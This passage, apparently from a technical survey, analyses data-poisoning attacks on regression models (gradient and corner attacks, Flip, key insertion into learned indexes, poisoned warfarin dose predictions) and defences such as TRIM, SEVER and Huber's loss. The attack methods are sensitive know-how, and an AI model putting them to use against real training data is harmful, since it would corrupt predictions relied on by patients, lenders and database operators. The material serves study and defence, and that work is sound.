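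In a ridge regression where the chance of a value above t is t^(−q) and the poisoned responses grow with the threshold, the excess error at the best threshold depends on the poisoning rate ε. It grows as ε^(2 − 2/q) if records far outnumber predictors, and as ε^(q/(q + 2)) if the two numbers grow in proportion. For q = 2 the powers are 1 and ½, and simulations matched both. If a defender then cuts the poisoning rate by a factor of 100, the excess error falls by a factor of 100 in the first case and only 10 in the second, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case. It falls least when records and predictors grow in proportion because each coefficient then depends on just a few records, too few to dilute a poisoned one.

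The model is artificial because each record carries information about only one coefficient. But heavy tails are common in data on incomes, insurance claims and prices, so a defender with such data should not rely on the square law.

### Deletion audits

Formulas for the effect of one record also help show how few records in an existing dataset support a finding. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest set of records whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. They were concerned with missing data and findings that do not carry over to other populations, but the calculation is also relevant to poisoning.

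One example is a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. The original analysis regressed each household's business profit on whether it was in the group offered access to credit. It estimated that access lowered profit by $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88, so the effect was not statistically significant. Removing a single household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

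The shift must have come from an enormous residual, because every household has tiny leverage when there is one yes-or-no predictor and both groups are large. If the groups were about equal in size, one household could move the estimate by $4.95 only if its recorded two-week profit was some $41,000 away from its group's average. The record may have been genuine, but anybody able to enter one such record could have decided the sign of the result.

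A deletion audit gives a minimum for what an adversary could do by altering responses. If removing k records would move the line to a new position, an adversary can get the same refitted line by keeping those records and changing their responses to lie exactly on it. An adversary who can freely choose k responses can therefore do at least as much as one who deletes k records, and usually much more. Findings that fail the audit are exposed to poisoning, and those that pass may be too.

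Broderick and colleagues calculate that testing every set of four records out of 400, at one second each, would take over 33 years. They instead give each record an influence score, remove the records with the largest scores in the chosen direction, and refit once to confirm the effect. For a prediction, the score is the record's weight times its residual. This omits the divisor 1 − h from the exact deletion formula, which makes little difference for the Mexican households but matters in small tables. If the record at x = 9 in the nine-record example has a residual of 10, its score is 3.8, but removing it lowers the prediction there by 6.1.

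Collecting more data does not make an estimate less sensitive to removing a fixed share of its records. When the influence scores follow a normal curve, removing the 1% of records with the largest scores moves the estimate by 0.0266σ, where σ/√n is the standard error for n records. This shift stays the same as n grows, but the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96σ/√n to either side of the estimate, narrows. Beyond about 5,400 records, the shift takes the estimate outside the interval. A narrow confidence interval is therefore no evidence that a model can withstand an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data.

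The refit can prove that a finding is fragile but not that it is robust, because the scores may have missed a smaller set of records. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) regressed house values in 506 census tracts around Boston on the share of land zoned for large lots and the crime rate. A greedy search, which removes the most influential record, recalculates and repeats, had to remove 90% of the tracts before the effect of zoning disappeared. Their own algorithm had to remove only 27%, and they proved that removing less than 8% would not be enough. The 27% were all the tracts with any such zoning, and all had low crime. Removing one made little difference while the others remained, so the greedy search removed other tracts instead.

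Moitra and Rohatgi also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the worst-case time for an exact audit must grow exponentially with the number of predictors. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) gives a method that finds the exact minimum number of removals almost instantly when the regression has only one yes-or-no predictor. To turn a positive effect negative, the method only needs to consider removing the highest responses from the treated group and the lowest from the other group. It confirmed that removing one record is enough in the Mexican trial and in a similar trial in Ethiopia with 3,113 records.

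Freund and Hopkins also found that published audits had overstated how many records must be removed to reverse a result. In a study of imprisonment in the American South, the original researchers reported that a reversal would require removing 97 of 504 records, but Freund and Hopkins did it with 28. A study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth had reported 5.1% of the records, and Freund and Hopkins needed 2.8%. In both cases, the original researchers had treated the set they found as the smallest possible.

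In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) later proved that no set of 0.7% or less of the records can reverse the finding of the study of dictatorships, which has over 200 predictors. The smallest share that can reverse it is therefore between 0.7% and 2.8%. They note that the same method can audit a single prediction instead of a coefficient, which is what someone assessing a forecasting model would usually want.

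Researchers disagree about what makes a finding fragile. Broderick and colleagues stress that a finding can be fragile even with a correct model and no outliers, if the effect is small relative to the noise. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove that OLS estimates barely move when the removed records are a vanishing share of the table, as long as the records are independent and extreme values are rare. They also prove that the estimates do move when the share stays fixed, so the two positions are compatible. They differ over cases in which a handful of records is decisive, where the evidence favours extreme values as the explanation. In data on a Mexican aid programme, removing five of 4,543 households reversed one estimate, which had not been statistically significant. Those five households' recorded consumption averaged 2,018 pesos, against 219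 for the whole table.

Azar and colleagues refitted the six regressions from that programme with Huber's method. For two of the more fragile ones, the number of removals needed in a greedy search rose from 21 to 124 in one and from 26 to 162 in the other. In the regression that had been reversed by removing five households, removing five was still enough, because the estimated effect was close to zero under either method.

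The study of dictatorships was also fragile because the records whose removal reverses its finding come from only a few countries and years. Each government reports all of its country's growth figures, so an adversary would need to corrupt only a few statistics offices to exploit this, rather than 110 unrelated records.

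## Searching for the most damaging set of records

As with the Boston tracts, an adversary who scores records one at a time can't reliably find the set that would most increase a model's overall error.

In the earlier example of nine records on the line y = 10x, suppose the adversary may add records with x between 1 and 9 and a response between 10 and 90. The clean line has an MSE of 0 on the nine true records. Adding one record at x = 9 with a response of 10 raises that MSE to 142, and so does adding one at x = 1 with a response of 90. Adding both raises it to 323. Adding two copies of the record at x = 9 raises it further, to 349, because they lower the line as well as tilting it. The two different records also tilt the line, but one pulls its middle down and the other pulls it up, so those shifts cancel.

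Trying every set of records is feasible only for tiny problems. With 100 possible values for x and 100 for y, there are 10,000 candidate records, so testing each one takes 10,000 refits, and testing every set of ten takes about 10³³.

### The bilevel problem

Jagielski and colleagues write the adversary's task as one optimization inside another:

choose P to maximise W(θ_P), where θ_P minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

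The adversary searches for the set of poisoned records, P, that causes the most damage, W, when the model is fitted to P together with the true training records, D. The fitting method minimises a loss, L, which includes any penalty on the coefficients. W can be, for instance, the MSE on validation data, which are clean records kept out of the fit. Researchers call this search bilevel optimization because the adversary must work out how the model will change when refitted to a set of records before scoring that set. A targeted adversary would calculate W on the chosen predictions only, and a black-box adversary would replace D with substitute data.

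For OLS the inner problem has an exact formula. The outer problem is hard because it can have many local maxima, which are sets of records that any small change makes less damaging, even though a more damaging set exists elsewhere. In the nine-record example, the pair at opposite ends is a local maximum with an MSE of 323. Moving either record slightly inwards lowers the MSE, so a search that proceeds by small improvements stops there and never reaches the maximum of 349.

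This affects how to read almost every number in the literature. An attack found by local search gives only a lower bound on the damage an adversary can do. Establishing the maximum requires an argument that covers every permitted set of records.

### Following the damage through the refit

Jagielski and colleagues use a local search adapted from Xiao and colleagues' attack on classifiers. The search starts by copying randomly chosen training records and reversing their responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a response of 0.8 becomes either 0.2 (a mirrored start) or 0 (a boundary start, which rounds the mirrored value to the nearer end of the scale). The researchers tried many other ways of choosing the starting predictors, but none did much better than random copying.

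The search then needs to know how a small change to one poisoned record alters the damage. That change affects W only through the refitted coefficients. After an OLS fit, the sum of xᵢ(xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ) over all records is zero, and it must still be zero after the record moves. If the record's predictors x_c change by dx and its response by dy, the coefficients must therefore change by

dθ = (XᵀX)⁻¹[x_c dy + r_c dx − x_c(θᵀdx)]

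Here X includes the poisoned records, and r_c is the record's residual after the refit. The term in dy is the response weight from the previous section. The other two terms appear because changing the record's predictors changes which coefficients it affects and what the model predicts for it. Multiplying dθ by the slope of W with respect to the coefficients gives the change in damage.

Suppose the adversary copies the true record at x = 7 and mirrors its response from 70 to 30. Adding this record raises the MSE to 23. Based on the derivatives, lowering the response adds about 1.1 to the MSE per unit, and raising x adds about 17 per unit. The search lowers the response and raises x at the same time, then resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, a step called projection. It refits the model and moves on to the next poisoned record, going through the whole set repeatedly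 until a pass adds almost nothing to W. In this example, the record ends up at x = 9 with a response of 10, where the MSE is 142.

The attack on classifiers moved only the predictors. From the same starting point, it would finish at x = 9 with the response still at 30 and an MSE of 80. Starting the response at the boundary would fix this without moving the response later. Mirroring is weakest for responses near the middle of the range. For example, a response of 0.45 becomes 0.55, so the poisoned record barely contradicts the true ones.

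### Why good poison lies near the corners

In OLS and ridge regression, the most damaging response for a given set of predictors is always at a limit of the permitted range. With the predictors fixed, the coefficients are linear in each response, so the MSE on clean records is an upward-curving quadratic in that response, and such a curve is highest at one end of any interval.

The case for extreme predictors is weaker. Jagielski and colleagues derive that, for OLS with few poisoned records, the derivative of the damage with respect to a poisoned response is approximately proportional to the gap between the poisoned and clean predictions at that record. If the poison has already pulled the line down there, lowering the response further does more damage. The search likewise tends to move the predictors away from the clean line and in the direction the fit is already shifting. This usually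 takes them to the edge of the range, but it doesn't prove that the edge is best. The starting responses matter so much because the search tends to amplify whatever shift they produce.

Their statistical attack skips the search and places records directly in the corners. It needs only rough statistics of the data and the model's predictions. On the house data, it generated the poison in about a tenth of a second, while the gradient search took 337 seconds against ridge and 408 against LASSO.

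### Drug doses, interest rates and house prices

In their main experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used 1,400 records from each of three data sets. The models predicted patients' weekly doses of warfarin (a blood thinner) in one, interest rates on loans from the platform Lending Club in another, and house prices in the third. They split each data set into thirds for training, validation and testing, which left about 467 training records, and averaged their results over five runs. They varied the poisoning rate, meaning the poisoned share of the combined training set, from 4% to 20%. At 20%, about 117 poisoned records join the 467 true ones.

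For LASSO on the house data, they compared several versions of the gradient search. All variables are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Starting responses | Values moved | Damage calculated on | MSE at 12% | MSE at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | x | Clean training data | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Boundary | x | Clean training data | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Mirrored | x and y | Clean training data | 0.040 | 0.052 |
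| Boundary | x and y | Clean training data | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Mirrored | x and y | Validation data | 0.369 | 0.369 |

The top row is the method adapted from Xiao and colleagues. Boundary starts alone tripled its error at the 20% rate. Also moving the responses did not increase the error further, as one would expect if they were already at the ends of the range. Calculating the damage on validation data had the largest effect, multiplying the error by seven. Training error may have been a poor measure of the damage, because a model with this many columns can fit its training records fairly well and still predict badly on other data.

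An MSE of 0.369 corresponds to a typical error of 0.61 on a scale where the cheapest house is 0 and the most expensive is 1, which makes the model useless. But the figure is identical at 12%, 16% and 20%, so either the attack had reached its maximum effect or there is an error in the search or the table. The paper's text also attributes the result to boundary starts, but its table lists it under mirrored starts.

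The same comparison on the loan data gave much smaller differences. At 20% poisoning, the adapted method reached an MSE of 0.027 and the best version reached 0.0376. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a straight line fits the loan data poorly, so the clean error was already high and poisoned records could not differ as much from the true ones.

Across all the experiments, poisoning raised the error to at most 155.7 times the clean error. If that maximum comes from LASSO on the house data, the clean MSE was about 0.0024, and even the weakest attack in the table raised it more than twentyfold. The multiple is this large partly because the clean model's error was so small.

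For warfarin, the researchers also calculated how far each patient's predicted dose moved at a poisoning rate of 20%:

| Share of patients | Change in dose with LASSO | Change in dose with ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 37% | at least 32% |
| 75% | at least 93% | at least 88% |
| 50% | at least 139% | at least 151% |
| 25% | at least 224% | at least 274% |
| 10% | at least 359% | at least 460% |

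The paper describes the 139% as an average for half of the patients and the 359% as a maximum. But its table gives quantiles, so each number is the minimum change for its group. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the doses still changed by at least 75%.

A change of more than 100% has to be an increase, unless the model predicts negative doses. The clean model's median dose was 30 mg a week, and raising it by 139% gives about 72 mg. Only a tenth of the clean model's predictions exceeded 52.5 mg. A clinic that compared predictions with its usual range of doses would notice many of the inflated ones, so the table is better evidence of damage to the model than of harm to patients.

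### Too many columns for the rows

The researchers gave each category its own column of 0s and 1s, which left the house data with 275 columns for about 467 training rows. If none of the columns were redundant, the average leverage in an OLS fit would be 0.59 for the house data, 0.36 for warfarin (167 columns) and 0.19 for loans (89 columns). A penalty on the coefficients would lower these figures.

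Columns for rare categories are especially vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose a model predicts the average price in each neighbourhood, and the five real houses in a small neighbourhood have an average price of 0.2. Adding five poisoned records with a price of 1 raises the prediction for that neighbourhood to 0.6. If the model instead predicted a single average for all 467 houses, the same five records would raise it by less than 0.01.

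Jagielski and colleagues did not vary the number of columns while holding the rows fixed, so their results don't show whether the shortage of rows caused the 0.369. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues came closest to that test in *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025). They attacked ridge regression on house data with 300 training records, using all 35 numerical features together with 5, 10 or 19 categorical ones. When the attack adjusted only the numerical features, the MSE at the highest poisoning rate was 0.0274 in all three cases. The extra categorical features may still have changed the clean error, and so the ratio of poisoned to clean error.

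That result doesn't rule out the columns as a cause. The attack could not exploit the categories, and the researchers had tuned the ridge penalty by cross-validation on clean data, which should limit the influence of rare columns. Still, a table with fewer rows and a comparable set of features produced an error less than a tenth of 0.369, so the ratio of columns to rows cannot be the only cause. The model, the penalty and the adversary's control over the responses also differed. I would treat 0.369 as a warning about wide tables with few rows, not as an estimate for a model with thousands of records per column.

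### Evidence that the searches stop short

Several of these results show that the gradient search missed better attacks. The statistical attack raised the error of LASSO on the loan data 11% more than the best gradient attack did. In a separate test of ridge on PDF files, it outperformed the gradient attack by 40%. The gradient search could have chosen every record that the statistical attack produced, because both had the same permitted range.

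In black-box experiments, Jagielski and colleagues designed poison against substitute data and then added it to the real training set. For LASSO on house prices, this poison produced 78% more error than poison designed against the real training set, and for ridge on warfarin doses it produced 30% more. An adversary who knew the real data could have used the same records, so here too the white-box search had not found the worst case. Luck in the random splits may explain some of the difference. For ridge on house prices, the substitute poison did only about half as much damage as the poison designed against the real data.

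Guedes-Ayala and colleagues changed only the order of the search and raised the error on the house data by up to 7.8%. An earlier method by Şuvak and colleagues added poisoned records in batches, optimising each batch before adding the next. The new version inserts all the poisoned records at the start, then adjusts one batch at a time while the rest stay in the table. Both versions have the same objective and use the same local solver.

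Withstanding a gradient attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust. Running the search from several starting points and adding the statistical attack takes little extra computation, and the defender should judge the model by the most damaging result.

### Reversing responses without knowing the model

Müller and colleagues designed an attack, called Flip, that works without the gradient or queries and needs only a sample of similar data and the lowest and highest plausible responses. For each record in the sample, the adversary calculates how far the response could move within those limits. The adversary then copies the records whose responses could move furthest, keeps their predictors and sets each response to the limit farther from its original value.

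If the sample is the nine-record example and the adversary is limited to two poisoned records, Flip chooses x = 1 and x = 9 and reverses both responses. This is the pair at opposite ends of the range, and it gives an MSE of 323. The adversary gets within 8% of the 349 that two copies of the same record give, without knowing what kind of model will be trained on the data.

Flip also works on some models that resist the statistical attack. A neural network or other non-linear model can fit the poison in the corners of the range, where few true records lie, and leave its other predictions almost unchanged, so the poison does little harm. Flip keeps genuine predictor values, so a poisoned record contradicts true records in the same region and the model cannot fit both. The gradient method scales poorly to neural networks because, as Müller and colleagues note, solving for the change in the parameters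 takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, and even small networks in common use have millions.

The researchers tested attacks and defences on 26 data sets, of which the warfarin study is the easiest to interpret. Its data came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the records on average. The researchers added 2% poisoned records, about as much as one contributor could have supplied. The typical absolute error across seven kinds of model rose by about 30%, from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by 21%. For a neural network, the error rose from 10.05 to 12.33.

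These numbers are much less dramatic than the doubled doses at a 20% poisoning rate, but they are more useful for assessing a real model. A single contributor could plausibly supply 2% of a medical data set, and a 30% increase in error is easier to overlook than absurd predictions. Flip is not an optimal attack, so 30% is again a minimum for the damage one dishonest contributor could do.

### Measuring the wrong kind of damage

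Jagielski and colleagues calculate the damage on clean records only. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) keep the gradient search but change what it maximises. Their attack, Nopt, uses the loss on the clean and poisoned training records together, relative to the loss on the clean ones. They report that it produces larger errors than the older attack at the same poisoning rate.

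The trouble with this objective is that poisoned records can raise it without changing any prediction. In the nine-record example, an attacker could add two records at x = 5, with responses of 10 and 90. Their effects on the line cancel, so it doesn't move, but the total squared error on the training table rises by 3,200.

The objective can also favour the weaker of two attacks. The total squared error over all 11 records is 8,348 for the pair at opposite ends and 7,291 for two copies in the same corner, so Nopt would rank the opposite pair higher, although it does less damage to the true records. An increase in training loss matters to an adversary who wants the model's owner to lose confidence in it, one of the aims Wen and colleagues mention. But error on clean test data is a better measure of how wrong the predictions will be.

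### Categories and exact solvers

These gradient attacks can set every column to any value from 0 to 1, including columns that represent categories. A poisoned record can therefore place a house in two neighbourhoods at once, or 40% in one of them. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues write that earlier attacks treated categories as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards, which can weaken the attack.

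They instead require each poisoned record to have exactly one category per feature, so that its columns for, say, neighbourhood contain a single 1. This makes the problem a mixed-integer one, with both continuous and yes-or-no choices. They then replace the inner optimization with the equations that hold at the minimum of the ridge loss. A general-purpose solver can in principle search the resulting single problem exhaustively and prove that its answer is the best possible.

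In practice, the solver Gurobi managed this only for one poisoned record and at most two features of each type. With three poisoned records, it struggled to improve on its first solutions. It made no useful progress on data sets of the size used in earlier experiments.

The researchers therefore used a heuristic, a procedure that usually finds good answers but is not guaranteed to. It first optimises the numerical features by local search. Then, for each poisoned record, it uses the model's coefficients to find the combination of categories that raises the prediction most and the one that lowers it most. It picks the combination that puts the prediction further from the record's response, and keeps the change if the model's error rises. For example, a poisoned house with a false price of 0 would get the neighbourhood and building type whose coefficients raise the predicted price most. After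 refitting the model and working through all the records, it optimises the numerical features again.

The experiments added between 12 and 60 poisoned records to 300 training records, for poisoning rates of about 4% to 17%. Over ten random splits, the heuristic raised the test error by 1% to 6% more than the method of Şuvak and colleagues. With a much weaker ridge penalty on the house data, the advantage grew to between 11% and 31%, so the choice of categories matters most when the penalty constrains the coefficients only weakly. Both methods held the false responses fixed at the boundary. The argument about corners supports this only in part, because it shows that the best response is at one end, but the search never checks whether it should be the other end.

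Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they do not know how far their attacks are from the optimum. Related work on classification suggests that the distance could be large. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied a model that predicts the probability of a category, using training sets of roughly 60 to 1,400 records. A local solver found attacks in under a second on seven of eight data sets, and its attacks cut accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points. A global solver, given an hour for each of 128 runs, never proved that its best attack was optimal.

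The global solver provided upper limits on the damage. With the researchers' new formulation, these limits were between 4% and 78% above the best attack found, and the true worst case lies somewhere between that attack and the limit. These percentages measure a classifier's loss and don't carry over to models that predict house prices or drug doses, but the adversary's problem has the same structure for those models, and current solvers have the same difficulty with it.

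### Poisoning a database index

Researchers have come close to settling the question for one kind of regression, which is used in learned database indexes. A database index finds the position of a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted list. A learned index fits a regression with the key as the predictor and its rank in the list as the response, then searches near the predicted position to correct the error. Ranks divided by the number of keys form the cumulative distribution of the data, so the literature calls this regression on cumulative distributions.

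An adversary who inserts a key chooses its value x but not its rank y, which follows from x. The insertion also raises the rank of every larger key by one, so a single poisoned record can change the y values of many legitimate records.

Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, analyse an adversary who knows every key and may insert unused whole numbers between the smallest and the largest. They calculate the MSE over all keys in the index, including the inserted ones. They prove that the best single insertion, if any insertion raises the error, is right next to an existing key. Moving an inserted key within a gap between two existing keys changes no ranks, and the MSE never rises and then falls as the key moves across the gap, so it is highest at one end. With n keys, the adversary has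 at most 2(n − 1) positions to test.

Kornaropoulos and colleagues, who proposed the attack in 2022, built larger sets greedily, adding one key at a time and choosing the best each time. They reported that this matched an exhaustive search on every data set they tried. Sato and colleagues found a counterexample with seven keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The clean MSE is 0.13. The best single insertion is 12, which raises the MSE to 0.2984, just ahead of 37 at 0.2978. For two insertions, the greedy method chooses 12 and then 10, which gives an MSE of 0.56, but inserting 37 and 38 gives 0.60.

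For larger sets, every inserted key in an optimal attack provably touches an existing key, either directly or through an unbroken run of other inserted keys. This makes an exact search possible for small problems. With 50 keys spread over a range of 1,000 and five insertions, this restriction cuts the number of possible sets from about 6 trillion to at most 88 million. In 3,000 tests on such problems, with one to five insertions, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93% of the true maximum.

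They also derived an upper limit on the MSE an attack can cause, which a computer can calculate quickly for much larger indexes. To do this, they let the adversary insert the same key repeatedly and choose the keys after seeing the slope of the line instead of before. No real attack can do more damage than this stronger adversary. In the main tests with 1,000 keys, the limit was at most 1.25 times the greedy attack's MSE, and 1.03 times on average. It was looser in some tests with other numbers of keys, where the greedy attack reached as little as 64% of the limit.

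The damage is large relative to the number of insertions. Adding 40 keys to 1,000 (a poisoning rate of 3.8%) raised the MSE by a factor of up to 10. Adding 200 (16.7%) made lookups up to 1.6 times slower, while adding 200 random keys had almost no effect. Lookup time grows more slowly than the error because the search around the predicted position doubles its range at each step.

These proofs depend on the simplicity of the problem. The adversary chooses only the key for each poisoned record, whereas each poisoned house in the experiment above required choosing 275 predictor values and a price. Learned indexes also usually combine many small regressions, and the results apply to each regression but not to the whole index. For a single regression, though, an operator who can tolerate a tenfold rise in MSE can use the upper limit to calculate a number of insertions that is safe whatever keys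 the adversary picks.

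## Fitting a model to records that may be corrupted

Guaranteed limits on the damage, like the one for learned indexes, are rare. Most defenders instead change the fitting method, either to limit each record's influence on the model or to leave out suspicious records.

### Capping the pull of a residual

Huber's loss is the same as the squared loss for small residuals, but grows more slowly once a residual r passes a threshold k:

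loss = ½r² if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − ½k² if |r| > k

In the spring model, this means the force stops growing once a spring has stretched by k. In the earlier flat-line example, nine records had a response of 0 and a tenth had a response of 1,000, which moved the least squares line to 100. With k = 1, the tenth record pulls with a force of 1, and the other nine each pull back with a force equal to the line's height. The line settles at 1/9, or about 0.11, and would settle there even if the tenth response were a million.

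Huber's loss also works well on the nine records on the line y = 10x. Adding a false response of 10 at x = 9 lowers the OLS prediction there by 21.9, but lowers the Huber prediction by only 0.4 when the threshold k is 1. Real data are noisier and need a higher threshold, which raises the possible damage in proportion. With k = 10, the false record lowers the Huber prediction by 3.8.

Huber's loss caps the residual, but a record's pull on the slope is its capped residual multiplied by its x value, which has no cap. With k = 1, the false record at x = 1,000 that cut the OLS slope from 10 to less than 0.001 flattens Huber's line even more, to a slope of about 0.00004. The nine true records have a combined pull of at most 20, which the false record balances with a residual of 0.02. Using Huber's loss therefore requires a separate check on the predictors.

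### Fitting the records that agree

RANSAC fits the model to a small random sample, counts how many of the other records lie close to the result, and tries again if too few do. If a share ε of the records is poisoned, the probability that a sample of s records is clean is about (1 − ε)^s. For a straight line, s can be 2, so at a poisoning rate of 20% about 64% of samples are clean. At the same rate, a sample big enough to determine every coefficient for the 275 columns of the 2018 house data would be clean about twice in 10²⁷ attempts. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) note in *Sever* that RANSAC can therefore tolerate bad records only up to a share of around one divided by the number of predictors.

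In least trimmed squares, the defender decides how many records to keep, and the method looks for the coefficients and the subset of that size that together give the smallest squared error. There are 55 subsets to try when the defender keeps nine of 11 records, but more than 10¹²⁵ when the defender keeps 467 of 584, as in the house experiment at a 20% poisoning rate.

TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed, starts by fitting the model to a random subset the size of the clean table. It then calculates every record's residual, keeps the same number of records, choosing those with the smallest residuals, and refits the model. It repeats this selection and refitting. Neither selecting records nor refitting can raise the error on the kept records, and there are finitely many subsets, so the process must stop. In their experiments, it stopped after a few dozen rounds at most.

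Suppose an adversary adds two records with a response of 10, at x = 6 and x = 9, to the nine records on the line y = 10x. OLS on all 11 records predicts 63 at x = 9 instead of 90. TRIM keeps nine records. Suppose its random start leaves out the true records at x = 1 and x = 9, so the first fit is y = 24.7 + 2.9x. The table gives the residuals in each round, with asterisks marking the two records that TRIM then drops.

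| Record (x, y) | Residual in round 1 | Residual in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | −17.7 | 0.0 |
| 2, 20 | −10.6 | 1.5 |
| 3, 30 | −3.6 | 3.0 |
| 4, 40 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 5, 50 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| 6, 60 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| 7, 70 | 24.6 | 9.1 |
| 8, 80 | 31.7 | 10.6 |
| 9, 90 | 38.7* | 12.1 |
| 6, 10 (poisoned) | −32.4 | −42.4* |
| 9, 10 (poisoned) | −41.3* | −67.9* |

The first round drops one poisoned record and one true one. The refitted line, y = 1.5 + 8.5x, is close enough to the true line that the two poisoned records now have the largest residuals. Dropping them gives y = 10x exactly.

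Suppose the random start leaves out the true records at x = 8 and x = 9 instead. The first fit is y = 22.5 + 2.3x, and the two records with the largest residuals are the two it left out. TRIM stops there and predicts 43 at x = 9, which is worse than OLS with no defence. The MSE on the kept records is 437, compared with 0 for the correct subset, so running TRIM from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest error would expose the mistake.

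### What the TRIM theorem guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the best possible trimmed fit. Let α be the number of poisoned records per clean record. For OLS, at least a share 1 − α of the clean records have an MSE, under the trimmed model, of no more than

1/(1 − α) × the clean model's MSE on the clean records

With 20 poisoned records per 100 clean ones, the factor is 1.25. The trimmed fit keeps the 100 records that give the smallest total squared error. It could have kept the 100 clean ones, so its total is no larger than the clean model's total on those records. At most 20 of the kept records are poisoned, so at least 80 are clean. Even if those 80 account for all of the error, their average squared error is at most 100/80, or 1.25, times the clean model's.

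At a poisoning rate of ε, the factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The rate is the poisoned share of all records, so 20 poisoned records per 100 clean ones is a rate of 16.7%. The factor is 1.33 at a rate of 20% and 3 at 40%, and it grows without bound as the rate approaches 50%.

The theorem holds however the adversary chose the poison, but it applies only to the best subset, which the algorithm may miss, as it did from the second start above. For ridge and LASSO, the limit also includes the penalty term, which can make it looser. The defender also has to know the number of poisoned records.

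More seriously, the guarantee may not cover up to 20 of the 100 clean records. Suppose 80 of the clean records are houses in a town and 20 are houses in a village, and the model predicts the average price in each place. An adversary adds 20 village houses, all with the same false price. Because real village prices vary, the model can fit the false records more closely than the real ones, and the best trimmed fit may drop every real village house. All predictions for the village are then wrong, but the theorem still holds because the 80 town houses fit well.

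Jagielski and colleagues argue that the covered clean records should resemble the other clean records, so the factor of 1.25 roughly applies to clean data in general. That would be reasonable if clean records were left out at random, but trimming drops the ones that fit worst, and an adversary can influence which those are.

### The 2018 comparison

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on the warfarin, loan and house data against their strongest gradient attacks. They compared it with Huber's method, RANSAC and RONI (Reject On Negative Impact). RONI fits the model with and without each record and rejects the record if including it makes predictions on a validation sample much worse. Researchers designed RONI for spam filters, where one email stuffed with dictionary words can noticeably worsen the filter. In a regression, each poisoned record may worsen predictions too little for RONI to detect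 it, and the validation sample may also contain poisoned records.

Several defences increased the error of poisoned models. For ridge regression, Huber's method raised the poisoned model's MSE by a factor of 3.28 and RONI raised it by 18%. RANSAC lowered it, but only to 4.66 times the clean model's MSE. A sparse regression method by Chen and colleagues, which assumes uncorrelated predictors, increased error by a factor of up to 63,087 compared with the undefended model.

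TRIM's error was never more than 1% above the clean model's. For LASSO on the house data, it was 6.4% lower, presumably because TRIM also dropped some genuine outliers. TRIM was also the fastest method, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.9 for Huber's method and 15.7 for RONI.

The researchers gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned records, which favours it in the comparison. They also helped some rivals by picking the best of five settings for RANSAC and Huber's method. A bigger weakness is that the attacks targeted ordinary ridge and LASSO and were not adapted to TRIM.

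### Looking for a shared direction

Diakonikolas and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests of ridge regression. Most filters did worse than removing nothing, because they discarded mainly good records, which gave the poisoned records more weight.

SEVER removes records based on how they pull on the model's coefficients. For least squares, a record's pull is its residual multiplied by its predictors, which is proportional to the gradient of its squared error. To shift a model, poisoned records need large gradients that point in a similar direction. SEVER fits the model, subtracts the average gradient from each record's gradient, and finds the direction in which these centered gradients vary most. It scores each record by the square of its centered gradient's component in that direction, removes the records with the highest scores, and refits the model.

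With many predictors, a gradient's direction reveals much more than its length. Suppose a model has 100 coefficients and each component of a clean gradient typically has a size of 1. A clean gradient then has a length of about 10, but extends only about 1 in any one direction. A defender who checks only length would not notice a poisoned gradient of length 8. But if 5% of the records have such gradients and all point the same way, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 4, and the poisoned records' scores are around 64 times the typical clean score.

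The main regression test used 3,084 training records on drug compounds, with 410 predictors. The attack added records that cancelled the correlation between the predictors and the response, which pushed every ridge coefficient towards zero. When poisoned records made up 9.1% of the training data (ten per 100 clean ones), SEVER had a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 for a model trained only on clean records. SEVER recovered much of the lost accuracy but was only slightly better than the best alternative. The researchers also tuned the attack against SEVER and report that the error stayed fairly small.

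SEVER can detect some poisoned records only after it has removed other records. In a test on a spam classifier, two rounds of filtering left an error of 13.5% under one attack. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six attacks that had caused trouble.

A theorem for SEVER covers linear models with independent noise and predictors that are not too heavy-tailed. It shows that the error in the coefficients is at most proportional to √ε, where ε is the poisoning rate, regardless of the number of predictors, d. Simpler filters can tolerate only a poisoning rate of about 1/√d. But the theorem requires a number of records proportional to d⁵/ε². Ignoring the constant, that is about 10¹⁵ records for the drug data, so the experiment is the only evidence at realistic sizes. The version of SEVER in the experiment also used the known amount of poison to decide how many records to remove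 in each round.

### Repeating the fit on small subsets

Proda, a defence by Wen and colleagues, starts from many random subsets instead of one. It fits a model to each subset, keeps the records closest to that model, refits, and finally selects the result with the lowest MSE on the kept records. The defender draws enough subsets that the chance of every one containing poison is below 1 in 100,000. For subsets of s records, that number is

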